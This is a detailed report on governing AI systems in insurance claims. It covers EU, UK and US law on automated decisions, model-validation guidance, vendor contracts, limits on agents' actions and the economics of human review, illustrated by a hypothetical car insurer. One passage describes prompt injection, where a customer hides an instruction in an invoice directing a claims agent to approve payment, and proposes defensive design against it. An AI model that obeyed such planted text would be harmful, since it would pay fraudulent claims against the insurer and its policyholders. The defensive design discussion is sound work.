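Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a company in any industry makes solely by automated means, if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

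"Solely" raises the same difficulty as "sole basis". In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On that reading, the four-second denial still counts as automated.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without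 an explanation, since the bank might not know how the score worked and the bureau would deny having made a decision.

A company therefore cannot rely on calling its system's output a score. The practical test is how often staff depart from the score, and why. Suppose Larkfield operated in Germany and its handlers refused 490 of the 500 claims with a fraud score above 90. They may have examined each claim carefully, but a refusal rate of 98% would give a customer strong grounds to argue that the score had determined the outcome. The court ruled only on credit scores, so its reasoning may not apply to fraud scores in insurance.

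The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but not a human decision in every case, when AI is used to judge whether a person is creditworthy or to assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Developers must build the listed systems so that people can understand the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also help overseers stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. EU legislators postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

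The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the customer and let the customer respond, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The Act's test is clearer than the word "solely" alone, because it treats a decision as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The doctor's four-second review would probably fail that test too, but for many decisions British law would require the company to provide safeguards rather than ban the automation.

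### The federal order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considers excessive. The order created a task force at the Department of Justice to sue states, required the Department of Commerce to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and put some federal funding at risk, including money for broadband.

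The order has not displaced any of the laws in the table. It "does not (and cannot) preempt state law", according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's presentation *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026). Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has to start with Congress. By 16 July 2026, four months after the deadline, the Commerce Department had not published its list.

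State insurance laws have extra protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. A federal law does not override a state law passed "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance" unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance. The Supreme Court has also read the Act as removing the usual limits on state insurance laws that burden interstate trade, which rules out another of the task force's main arguments. Law360's *What Trump order limiting state AI regs means for insurers* (2025) concludes that the order should have no direct effect on insurance rules and that the real concern is what Congress might do.

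Courts could still strike down state insurance rules, because McCarran-Ferguson cannot protect a state law that violates the Constitution. In April 2026, the federal government joined a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a Colorado law on AI discrimination. The government argued that the law denied people equal protection by pushing companies to consider race and sex when building their systems. Colorado has since revised the law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warns that state insurance rules against discriminatory outcomes could face similar challenges.

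That argument does not fit a rule about who signs a denial, because such a rule treats every patient alike. But it could threaten other parts of the same statutes, since California and Washington also forbid insurers to use AI that discriminates indirectly.

Congress is harder to predict. By early 2026, it had twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined, according to KFF Health News. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). A ban limited to development might not affect rules on how insurers use AI, depending on the final text. Later that month, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that Congress had stalled and that states were regulating more.

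According to Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes*, the NAIC objected that the order creates legal uncertainty, which might delay both business decisions and consumer protections. The state laws still give insurers a fairly clear basis for deciding what to build now, because they are in force or have a start date. An order directing federal agencies to oppose those laws is no defence for ignoring them.

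### Florida's attempt to go beyond health insurance

Florida came close to requiring a human decision whenever an insurer refuses or reduces payment on an ordinary claim. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have applied to insurers generally, as well as to workers' compensation and health plans. For example, a person would have had to make the decision to pay only $3,000 on a $4,200 car claim.

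The bill's test was also stricter than "sole basis". Before an insurer refused or reduced a claim, a person with authority to make that decision would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of any AI system, check the accuracy of the system's output, and determine that the claim was not payable in full. The insurer would have had to record the decision-maker, the basis for the decision, and the date and time. A four-second approval would have been very difficult to defend, since the insurer's own records could have revealed it.

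Three insurance trade groups opposed the bill, arguing that it could make it harder to resolve claims quickly and that Florida law already required fair claims handling (Saunders, 2025, *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*). The bill's sponsor, Hillary Cassel, replied that nobody should lose a claim "based solely on an automated output". Hospital and doctors' associations supported the bill. The state's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, wanted a narrower approach, with disclosure, auditing and a person at each company who understands the system. The House backed the bill on 5 March 2026, but it died in a Senate committee eight days later (Florida Senate, 2026, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*).

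Insurers make similar objections elsewhere. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a group of non-profit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of state and federal rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), industry representatives called a model law on AI in claims premature when a national group of state insurance legislators considered it.

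The cost of human review depends on how many decisions need it. Suppose Larkfield refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 claims a year and reduces another 2,000, and an independent analysis of each takes 20 minutes. That is 1,000 hours of work, which at $60 an hour costs $60,000, or $6 for each claim Larkfield receives. Handlers should already be doing much of this work. At the same pace, reviewing the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage health insurers denied in 2023 would take over a million hours, or more than 500 doctors working full time for a year.

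The objection that human review causes delay is weaker where insurers can automate approvals, as Washington expressly allows, because most people whose requests will be approved don't have to wait for a reviewer. California law is less clear. It bans only AI that denies, delays or modifies care, but it also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a professional, which could include approvals. Both states set deadlines for a decision, and California's is normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. An insurer with too few reviewers to meet the deadline therefore has to hire more of them or approve more requests.

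Patient advocates and doctors also dispute that automation has sped things up. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News that insurers already use AI and patients still face delays. In the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), the law's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, gave a different reason for reserving denials for physicians, which is that they have taken an oath to do no harm and AI systems have not. Her argument is about responsibility and would still apply if the system made fewer mistakes than the doctor.

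Many health insurers had already accepted part of the principle when they pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions, KFF notes. In the NAIC's 2025 survey, only 12% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to deny prior authorization requests, while 68% were using or exploring it to approve them, according to the Kansas researchers. If those answers are accurate, a ban on automated denials would disrupt relatively few companies.

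### Property claims, reserves and accounts

Florida's bill failed, so none of the state laws in the table would stop Larkfield from refusing a car claim automatically. Ordinary rules on fair claims handling still apply. At least 25 states have also issued guidance, modelled on an NAIC bulletin, saying that they expect insurers to control their AI in every line of insurance, but this guidance does not require a person to make the decision to refuse a claim. A Larkfield customer in Germany or Britain would have somewhat more protection, because refusing a large claim is probably a significant decision under the GDPR and its British counterpart.

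Reserves and accounts fall outside even those broader rules, which protect individuals from decisions made about them. If Larkfield let an AI system set its $8.4 million reserve for claims not yet reported, no customer could invoke Article 22. An actuary would still have to sign an annual opinion on the reserves, and executives would still answer for the accounts. But neither duty specifies who must check a particular AI-produced figure, so Larkfield would have to assign someone to do it.

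## Who owns the system, the tests and the override

The laws on refusing health care specify who must decide a case, but they mostly do not specify who tests the AI system, who approves its launch or who can switch it off. A car insurer has to settle all of this for itself. The table shows how Larkfield might do so for the tool that estimates repair costs from photographs.

| Task | Who owns it | What the owner does |
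|---|---|---|
| Purpose | System owner (the head of claims) | Writes down what staff may and may not use the tool for |
| Data | Data manager | Keeps garages' hourly rates and past repair bills correct and current |
| Building | Lead developer | Builds the tool, or connects one that Larkfield has bought |
| Developer's tests | Lead developer | Tests the tool with claims handlers and gives the validator the results |
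| Independent validation | Validator | Runs separate tests and reports errors and limits |
| Release | System owner | Approves or refuses the launch in writing |
| Single-case override | Reviewer (a claims handler) | Replaces a wrong estimate and records why |
| Monitoring | Claims analyst | Compares each month's estimates with the repair bills |
| Stopping the system | Duty claims manager | Switches the tool off without asking permission |
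| Audit | Internal auditor | Checks that everyone else did their job |

Each role also needs a named person and a deputy. If the validator resigns and nobody takes over, the table still looks complete, but the vendor's next update will go live untested.

### Tasks with two owners, or none

Suppose the claims and IT departments share responsibility for the list of garages' hourly rates. Each assumes the other has updated it, so the out-of-date labour rate stays in the tool. When someone discovers the $600,000 shortfall, each can reasonably say it thought the other was handling the rates.

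Shared control of the off switch can cost money even faster. Larkfield settles about 40 claims each working day, at an average of $4,200. If an agent starts paying every claim twice, the extra payments come to $168,000 a day. If two managers must agree to stop the agent and one is away for three days, Larkfield overpays by $504,000. This is why the duty manager in the table can stop the agent alone. Restarting can wait for the system owner, since handlers can settle urgent claims themselves in the meantime.

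It is probably better for the validator to report and the system owner to decide on release. If the validator had a veto, two people would own the release, and each might treat the other's signature as the real check. But a system owner such as the head of claims may be in a hurry to launch a tool that cuts costs, so if the owner wants to launch against the validator's advice, the decision should go to the chief executive, with the reasons in writing.

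Tasks with no owner tend to appear gradually. Edin Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst who spoke to US regulators in August, described what he calls fragile tool layering, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). A company adds a tool to an existing process without changing the workflow or deciding who is accountable. The pilot goes well, and more people use the tool and find new uses for it. The company realises only later that the process around the tool never caught up. In the same way, Larkfield could go from using its fraud score to choose which cars to inspect to using it to justify refusals. The new use would have had no approval, so nobody would have asked the validator to test it.

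Reviewers can lose ownership of the override if the figure they want exceeds their authority. Suppose a Larkfield handler can settle claims of up to $5,000 alone. The tool recommends $4,600, but the handler thinks the right figure is $6,200. Accepting the tool's figure takes one click, while overriding it means writing to a supervisor and waiting. Larkfield has made low estimates harder to correct than high ones, probably without intending to. It could let handlers exceed their limit by a fixed amount when they override, or guarantee a same-day answer from a supervisor.

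### The three lines

Many financial companies group these roles using the three-lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run the business and own its risks. At Larkfield, that means everyone in the table except the validator and the auditor. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who set standards and challenge the first line's decisions. A validator usually belongs to this line. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and takes no part in running what it audits.

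The model is most useful for keeping the auditor out of the other jobs. If Larkfield's auditor helps design the validation tests because the validator is busy, nobody will be left to judge those tests impartially the following year.

The model is less helpful on where to place the validator. The 2020 revision lets a company combine first-line and second-line roles, as small companies often have to. US bank regulators and insurance regulators have since taken different approaches to the validator's placement.

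### The American guidance for banks

In April 2026 three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is usually called SR 26-2. It covers banks, so it does not apply to Larkfield, but it addresses who should check a model.

The regulators ask for "effective challenge" from a model's development through to its monitoring. This means critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious error but cannot get a meeting with the head of claims would lack that standing.

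Under SR 26-2, developers may test a model together with the people who will use it. This makes sense because a claims handler knows which kinds of damage photographs tend to hide. Validation is a separate step that normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the regulators advise it to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. They also say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management.

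Where a bank includes internal audit in its model controls, the auditors judge whether the controls are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies. They would generally not repeat the development or validation work. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret. The bank should have the model validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, and keep comparing its output with real results.

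The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Larkfield collects about $60 million a year in premiums, so a bank of similar size would normally be well below that threshold.

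SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If Larkfield were a large bank, the guidance would cover its repair-cost model but not the tool that summarises medical reports or the agent that sends payments. A process that only matches two lists of codes, as Cigna describes PxDx, would probably be excluded too.

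Banks still have to control these systems, but they must use their general risk management practices to decide how. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says that the OCC and the two other regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The guidance will be least helpful for the systems that can do damage fastest until the regulators produce something more specific.

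### The NAIC's bulletin and its questions for insurers

State insurance regulators used a broader definition of AI. The NAIC's December 2023 model bulletin says insurers should have a written programme for using AI responsibly, run by senior managers who answer to the board for it. It also tells insurers to consider how independent the decision-makers and lines of defence are at each stage of a system's life.

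The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is the NAIC's draft set of questions for state examiners to use to find out what insurers have actually done. Exhibit A covers how many AI systems and models the insurer has, Exhibit B covers governance, Exhibit C covers the details of high-risk models, and Exhibit D covers the data the models use. Examiners can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI.

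Several of the questions are about ownership. Version 5.0, from late August 2026, asks which role maintains the AI programme, how the insurer assigns responsibility, and when it last tested each high-risk model. Examiners can also ask whether the person who validates and tests an in-house system is independent of its development. That question seems fairly new, because the equivalent item in version 2.0, from late 2025, asked about "transparency and testing procedures" but not about who carried them out.

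The draft lets insurers set their own criteria for high risk, which is a weakness because an insurer that rates its claims agent as moderate could avoid the detailed questions in Exhibit C. Examiners can partly guard against this by asking for a full list of models and an explanation of the ratings. According to a staff summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, version 5.0 explicitly requests this list, which earlier drafts only implied. Staff also added a question on how the insurer oversees third-party models.

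Twelve states began trying out the questions in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used them in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The states chose which companies to include, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

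Insurers' trade groups had objected before the pilot began. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) asked the NAIC to make participation voluntary, protect participants from penalties, focus on direct effects on consumers and drop Exhibit D. ACLI and seven other groups then signed a letter, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025), criticising how the NAIC was developing the pilot. According to the NAIC (2025), David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told regulators that the industry was united in seeing no need for a model law on AI and preferred further guidance.

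In February 2026 Karin Gyger of ACLI, an industry group, asked for a clearer statement that the questions create no new requirements, and Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, agreed to revise the sentence, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. Version 5.0 includes such a statement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* also describes the supplement as neither a certification scheme nor a new law.

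Regulators refused a more important request from ACLI, which wanted to exclude algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. Working group members replied that such algorithms still influence decisions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). They were right to refuse. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide. If so, the exclusion would have prevented examiners from asking about it, and few systems would have remained for a human reviewer to check.

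The working group planned two more rounds of revision and aimed to adopt version 7.0 at the NAIC's meeting in Dallas in November 2026. It is unclear whether it did, so an insurer preparing its answers should check for a version later than 5.0. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported on 16 November that California's insurance department was also asking the state's insurers how they use AI.

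### Does the validator need a separate department?

The bank guidance and the NAIC draft differ in how much weight they give to a validator's place in the company. The bank regulators play down organisational structure, but they still want challengers who are independent enough to be objective, and they mention conflicts of interest between development and validation teams. The NAIC asks about independence directly, but an insurer could answer "no" and explain why.

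The case for independent testing is that people tend to repeat their own assumptions. A developer who leaves the largest settlements out when tuning an injury-claims program would probably leave similar ones out of the test data, and the program would pass. Testing more carefully would not help, because the developer believes those settlements do not belong in the data. Someone who had no part in that choice is more likely to question it.

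A simple calculation supports the same conclusion. If a system has 100 faults and the developer's tests find 60, 40 remain. A validator who runs new tests and finds 60% of those leaves 16, while one who only rereads the developer's results leaves nearly all 40. However, this also supports the bank regulators' position, because a validator from a separate department could just reread the results.

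That is a real danger at a large insurer. Suppose an insurer has 300 models and ten validators. Each validator has 30 models to check a year, or about seven working days for each. The insurer can truthfully tell an examiner that its validators are independent, but seven days may be too short to do much more than read the developer's report. An examiner would learn more by asking for the tests the validators designed themselves. Still, a large insurer can easily afford to separate development from validation, and its developers may have bonuses that depend on launching on time, so the examiner should ask why if it lets them approve their own work.

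A strict rule on independence could backfire at a small company. Suppose only two people at Larkfield understand the repair-cost model, and both helped to build it. If Larkfield gives validation to its compliance officer, who has never tested a model, the test will be independent but lose most of its value. Requiring only rigour, however, would let the two developers check each other's work on a system they designed together.

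Larkfield has two better options. An actuary who works on prices could validate the claims tool, although colleagues who regularly check each other's models may be too lenient. Larkfield could also hire an outsider for fifteen days at $1,600 a day. The total of $24,000 is reasonable for a tool that affects every claim, because one wrong hourly rate can cause a $600,000 error. It would be too much to spend on a tool that sorts photographs into folders, and a colleague's check would be enough there.

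The bank regulators are therefore right that a separate department is unnecessary, but the NAIC's question is still worth asking of companies of any size. For any system that affects what customers pay or receive, the validator should be someone who neither built it nor chose its data, and who can take a bad result to someone senior to the system owner. After that, the best evidence is a validation that delayed or changed a launch. According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic similarly told regulators that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence.

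### Europe, Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada and the UK stress independence more than the American bank guidance does. Canada's federal financial regulator published its final guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, includes AI and machine learning, and separates the roles of model owner, developer, reviewer and approver. Lower-risk models can have a lighter review.

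The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) made independent validation one of the five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need. It doesn't cover insurers, although those with approved capital models have their own validation rules.

The UK also makes named individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the company breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime does not mention AI, but if Larkfield were British, it could not tell a regulator that "the claims team" was responsible for its claims agent.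 The senior manager might rank well above the system owner, and would want to see the validator's report.

The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers insurance AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including most of those a car insurer uses. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to these systems, and adds no new duties. Controls depend on the risk, and insurers are responsible for the systems they use, including those they buy.

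| Guidance | Who it covers | Who should validate | Generative and agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion; not binding | People independent enough to be objective, in any structure | Excluded |
| Supplement, version 5.0 (NAIC) | US insurers that an examiner chooses to question; a draft | Asks whether the validator is independent of development | Included |
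| EIOPA opinion | EU insurers, through national supervisors | Depends on the risk | Included |
| Guideline E-23 | Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, from May 2027 | An independent reviewer, with more depth for riskier models | Not excluded |
| SS1/23 | UK banks with approved capital models | An independent validator | Not excluded |

An insurer that works in several countries could require the same thing everywhere, a validator from outside the development team for any system with serious consequences. That rule would fit all five approaches.

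### Systems bought from a vendor

If Larkfield buys its repair-cost tool, the vendor does much of the building and some of the testing. Larkfield remains responsible for the results because it sold the policies, its regulator licensed it, and only it knows how its handlers use the estimates.

The contract can move some of the cost to the vendor, but usually not all of it. Suppose the vendor's tool contains the wrong hourly rate and underpays Larkfield's customers by $600,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of $150,000, Larkfield has to pay the other $450,000. It also has to explain the error to its regulator. Compensation is therefore less useful to Larkfield than rights that let it prevent the error or stop it early.

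Larkfield most needs the right to test the tool. The vendor will probably not hand over its code or training data, but Larkfield can run its own settled claims through the tool and compare the estimates with the bills. The contract should give Larkfield access to the same version that handles live claims and let it share the results with an outside validator and regulators. The NAIC's bulletin suggests similar terms where a vendor will accept them, including audit rights and a duty to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

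A test soon becomes out of date if the vendor can change the tool without warning. If Larkfield needs ten working days to retest, five days' notice means that it will use an untested version for at least a week. It should ask for about 15 days and the right to keep the old version until the test is finished. The contract also has to define a change to include new prompts, data, tools and computing budgets as well as a new model. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with same-day notice and a retest afterwards. Even routine updates can do great damage. At the August meeting, Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov recalled how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled airlines' systems in July 2024.

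Larkfield also needs the right to stop using the tool immediately, without a penalty, and to go back to a version that worked. It should be able to take its records and logs with it. The right to stop is only useful if enough people can still do the work. If 40 claims arrive each working day and the remaining handlers can settle 25 without the tool, the backlog grows by 75 claims a week, and managers will soon want to switch the tool back on. The NAIC draft asks insurers whether they cut staff when they introduced an AI system, and the answer gives examiners a good idea of whether the insurer could stop using it.

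Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of updates can be much harder to get than controls an insurer runs itself. A company of Larkfield's size has little influence over a large technology provider. Many insurers may also depend on the same vendor, model or cloud service, so one fault could affect them all at once. Each insurer sees only its own exposure.

Regulators may eventually help with this. In March 2026 the NAIC was working on a proposal for a registry of vendors that supply AI models and data to insurers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). An NAIC working group was still discussing changes to its wider framework for third parties that month, according to Silverstein (2026) of the law firm Foley & Lardner. A registry would show regulators which vendors many insurers rely on, but it would not in itself give Larkfield any testing rights.

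If a vendor refuses these terms, Larkfield can limit its use of the tool. It could let the tool mark damaged parts on a photograph while handlers set the amount, and rely on its weekly rerun of old claims to detect unannounced changes. Larkfield should not let the tool pay claims on its own unless Larkfield can test it, find out about changes in time and switch it off.

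## What the system may do alone and which cases go to a person

Once Larkfield has tested a system and can switch it off, it still has to decide what the system may do alone and which cases go to a reviewer. Speaking to US regulators in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best suggested judging each use by five factors, because the type of AI is a poor guide to what is at stake. The table adapts the questions in his slides, published by the NAIC (2026), and adds examples from Larkfield.

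| Factor | Question | A reason for tighter limits at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Does the output directly affect a customer or the company's finances? | The system recommends refusing claims |
| Autonomy | Does the system assist, inform or act? | It sends the money itself |
| Explainability | Can the insurer reconstruct why the system produced this result? | Nobody can tell a customer why the estimate was $900 |
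| Speed of change | How quickly can drift or an update change the results? | The vendor updates the model every two weeks |
| Vendor dependence | How far can the insurer test and override the system itself? | The vendor refuses to let Larkfield run tests |

AM Best offered the factors for discussion and does not use them to score insurers. A single score could be misleading. Suppose Larkfield rates its payments agent from 1 to 5 on each factor, and gives it 5 for stakes, 5 for autonomy and 1 for everything else. The average is only 2.6, although the agent can send money to the wrong people before anyone checks. Setting a separate limit based on each factor is safer. For example, Larkfield might cap payments when the stakes are high, and restrict a tool to supplying information if its vendor refuses to allow tests.

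Stakes and autonomy are a good starting point for choosing controls. A research assistant for underwriters (the staff who decide which customers to insure) is low on both, so its mistakes do limited harm. A tool that summarises claims for handlers has little autonomy but higher stakes, and Imsirovic said its reviewers need enough information, time and authority to question it. An agent that makes minor policy changes has more autonomy but lower stakes, so clear boundaries, logs and a way to undo mistakes matter most. An agent that routes and pays claims is high on both and needs all of these controls.

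Explainability matters most when a customer disputes a decision. At a July meeting of the same NAIC group, Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society gave the example of an insurer that used satellite images to judge the shape of his roof. He would want to know whether the insurer had looked at his roof or his neighbour's, and to be able to contest the result. If Larkfield's staff could not answer a question like that, the system should not make the decision alone.

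The NAIC's draft questions for state examiners cover how insurers assess reversibility, which is not one of the five factors. Reversibility is easy to overestimate, because a decision is reversible in practice only if the company is likely to find the error in time. Larkfield can reverse a wrongful refusal by paying the claim later, but only if somebody notices the mistake, and many customers never appeal.

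### Limits on each action an agent takes

An agent's limits should depend on the action, because looking up a claim is very different from paying it. Larkfield might start a new claims agent with these limits:

| Action | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person's approval | How Larkfield can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the claim it is working on | Opening other customers' files | It cannot, once private data has leaked |
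| Draft | Write summaries and letters | Sending a refusal | Delete the draft |
| Change a record | Correct an address or a repair date | Changing the cover, or deleting anything | Restore the earlier version |
| Pay | Pay up to $500 into a bank account that staff have verified | Larger sums, new accounts and second payments on a claim | Ask the recipient to return the money |

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If the agent malfunctioned overnight and made 2,000 payments of $450, Larkfield would lose $900,000 even though every payment was under $500. A daily cap of $45,000 would stop the agent after 100 payments. The payment software should enforce both limits, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

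These limits also depend on which tools the agent has. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the source of the agent-tool figures Imsirovic quoted, distinguishes narrow tools from general ones. A narrow tool does one job, such as looking up a policy. A general tool, such as one that controls a web browser, can do almost anything a person can do on a website. If Larkfield removed its agent's payment tool but gave it a browser and a login to the company's bank, the agent could still pay people.

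Payment tools are also easy to find. By February 2026, Stein had counted 1,578 public servers (programs that offer tools to agents) with payment functions, more than in the figures Imsirovic quoted. Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency, where payments can be harder to reverse. A developer at Larkfield could probably connect an agent to a payment service quickly, perhaps before the validator hears about it.

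Agents that read outside material are also at risk of prompt injection. For example, a dishonest customer could hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to approve the claim in full. The agent can act on that instruction only if it has a tool for doing so. Larkfield could therefore use one agent to read customers' documents and a separate program to make payments. The program would accept only a few fields, such as the claim number and the amount. A false amount could still get through, so the payment limits would remain necessary.

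Larkfield's log should let staff reconstruct each action. For a payment, it should record the documents the agent used, the version of the model and prompt, the permission the agent relied on, and the amount and account. If the log recorded only "claim paid", staff could see that something went wrong but not why.

The stop switch has to leave every claim in a known state. If someone stops the agent after it has marked a claim as paid but before it has sent the money, the customer may wait for weeks while the records show the claim as paid. Larkfield can test for this by stopping the agent halfway through 50 practice claims and checking each one. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared planning for such a stop to planning for the sudden loss of a key employee, according to NAIC minutes. The plan therefore has to cover how to switch the agent off and who will do its work afterward.

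Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate very large transfers. This would prevent some disasters, but having a person approve thousands of small payments a month would add cost and could introduce mistakes.

### What one review is worth

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong, how well reviewers correct its errors and how much harm they do by changing correct decisions. Suppose Larkfield has grown, now also sells windscreen and breakdown cover, and receives 10,000 claims a month, most of them small. Its system recommends 8,000 payments, of which 2% are wrong, and 2,000 denials, of which 10% are wrong.

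The figures in this example are illustrative. A wrongful denial costs $2,000 on average, including the harm to the customer. A wrongful payment costs $500, and a review costs $25. Reviewers have a catch rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 5%. Real catch rates vary so much that an insurer should measure its own.

The value of one review is:

(chance of error × catch rate × cost of error) − (chance of no error × false-override rate × cost of a wrong change) − review cost

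A reviewer who wrongly changes a denial creates a wrongful payment, which costs $500, while wrongly changing a payment creates a wrongful denial, which costs $2,000. The expected net benefit of reviewing a denial is therefore (0.10 × 0.60 × $2,000) − (0.90 × 0.05 × $500) − $25, or $72.50. For a payment, it is (0.02 × 0.60 × $500) − (0.98 × 0.05 × $2,000) − $25, or −$117.

| Per review | Denials | Payments |
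|---|---|---|
| Saved by correcting errors | $120.00 | $6.00 |
| Lost through wrong changes | $22.50 | $98.00 |
| Cost of the review | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Value at a 60% catch rate | +$72.50 | −$117.00 |
| Value at a 20% catch rate | −$7.50 | −$121.00 |

Larkfield should therefore review every denial, which is worth $145,000 a month. If it also reviewed every payment, it would lose $936,000 a month. Its reviewers would correct 96 wrongful payments but turn 392 good payments into wrongful denials. Some false overrides are hard to avoid, because experienced people disagree. According to the NAIC, Liu told regulators that different examiners may reach different outcomes on the same claim.

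Reviewing every payment would not be worthwhile even if reviewers caught every error. If 2% of payments are wrong and each error costs $500, reviewing them all would save an average of $10 per payment, but each review would cost $25.

Review is more likely to be worthwhile for payments with more at stake, especially if Larkfield reduces false overrides. It could require a second handler to agree before anyone refuses a claim that the system would have paid. If this cut the false-override rate to 0.5% without reducing the catch rate, then, counting the second handler's time, a review would be worthwhile where a wrong payment would cost more than about $3,000. Once the agent has a good record, Larkfield could use this figure to decide how far to raise the $500 limit.

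Larkfield should still check a random sample of the payments. Reviewing 200 a month costs $5,000. If the error rate is still 2%, the sample will contain about four errors, and reviewers with a 60% catch rate should find two or three of them. If they find eight genuine errors, the rate has probably risen and Larkfield needs to find out why. The formula leaves out the value of this information. Random checks also make it riskier for fraudsters to submit claims just below the agent's limit.

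Whether reviewing denials saves money depends heavily on the catch rate. The break-even point is just under 24%, and at 20% each review loses $7.50. Automating the denials still would not be sensible, because 200 wrongful denials a month would cost $400,000 without any review, only $15,000 less than the total cost with these weak reviews. Larkfield would do better to improve the reviews, or to stop the system from recommending denials and have handlers decide those claims themselves.

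The answer also depends on whose costs Larkfield counts. Suppose it counted a wrongful denial only when the customer complained, and one customer in ten did. The average cost would appear to be $200 instead of $2,000, and the value of reviewing a denial would fall to −$35.50. Based on these figures, the company would stop reviewing the decisions that hurt its customers most.

Whatever the formula shows, a California health insurer must have a qualified professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The formula assumes that reviewers catch the same share of every kind of error, but they would miss nearly all errors like those caused by a wrong labour rate. Reviewing more cases would therefore not replace testing.

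### When the system says it is sure

Some denials are much more likely to be wrong than others, so Larkfield might want to review only the doubtful ones. If *p* is the chance that a denial is wrong, the formula simplifies to $1,225*p* − $50, and a review is worthwhile when *p* is above about 4%. For payments, the formula is $400*p* − $125, so a review is worthwhile only when the chance that the payment is wrong is above about 31%.

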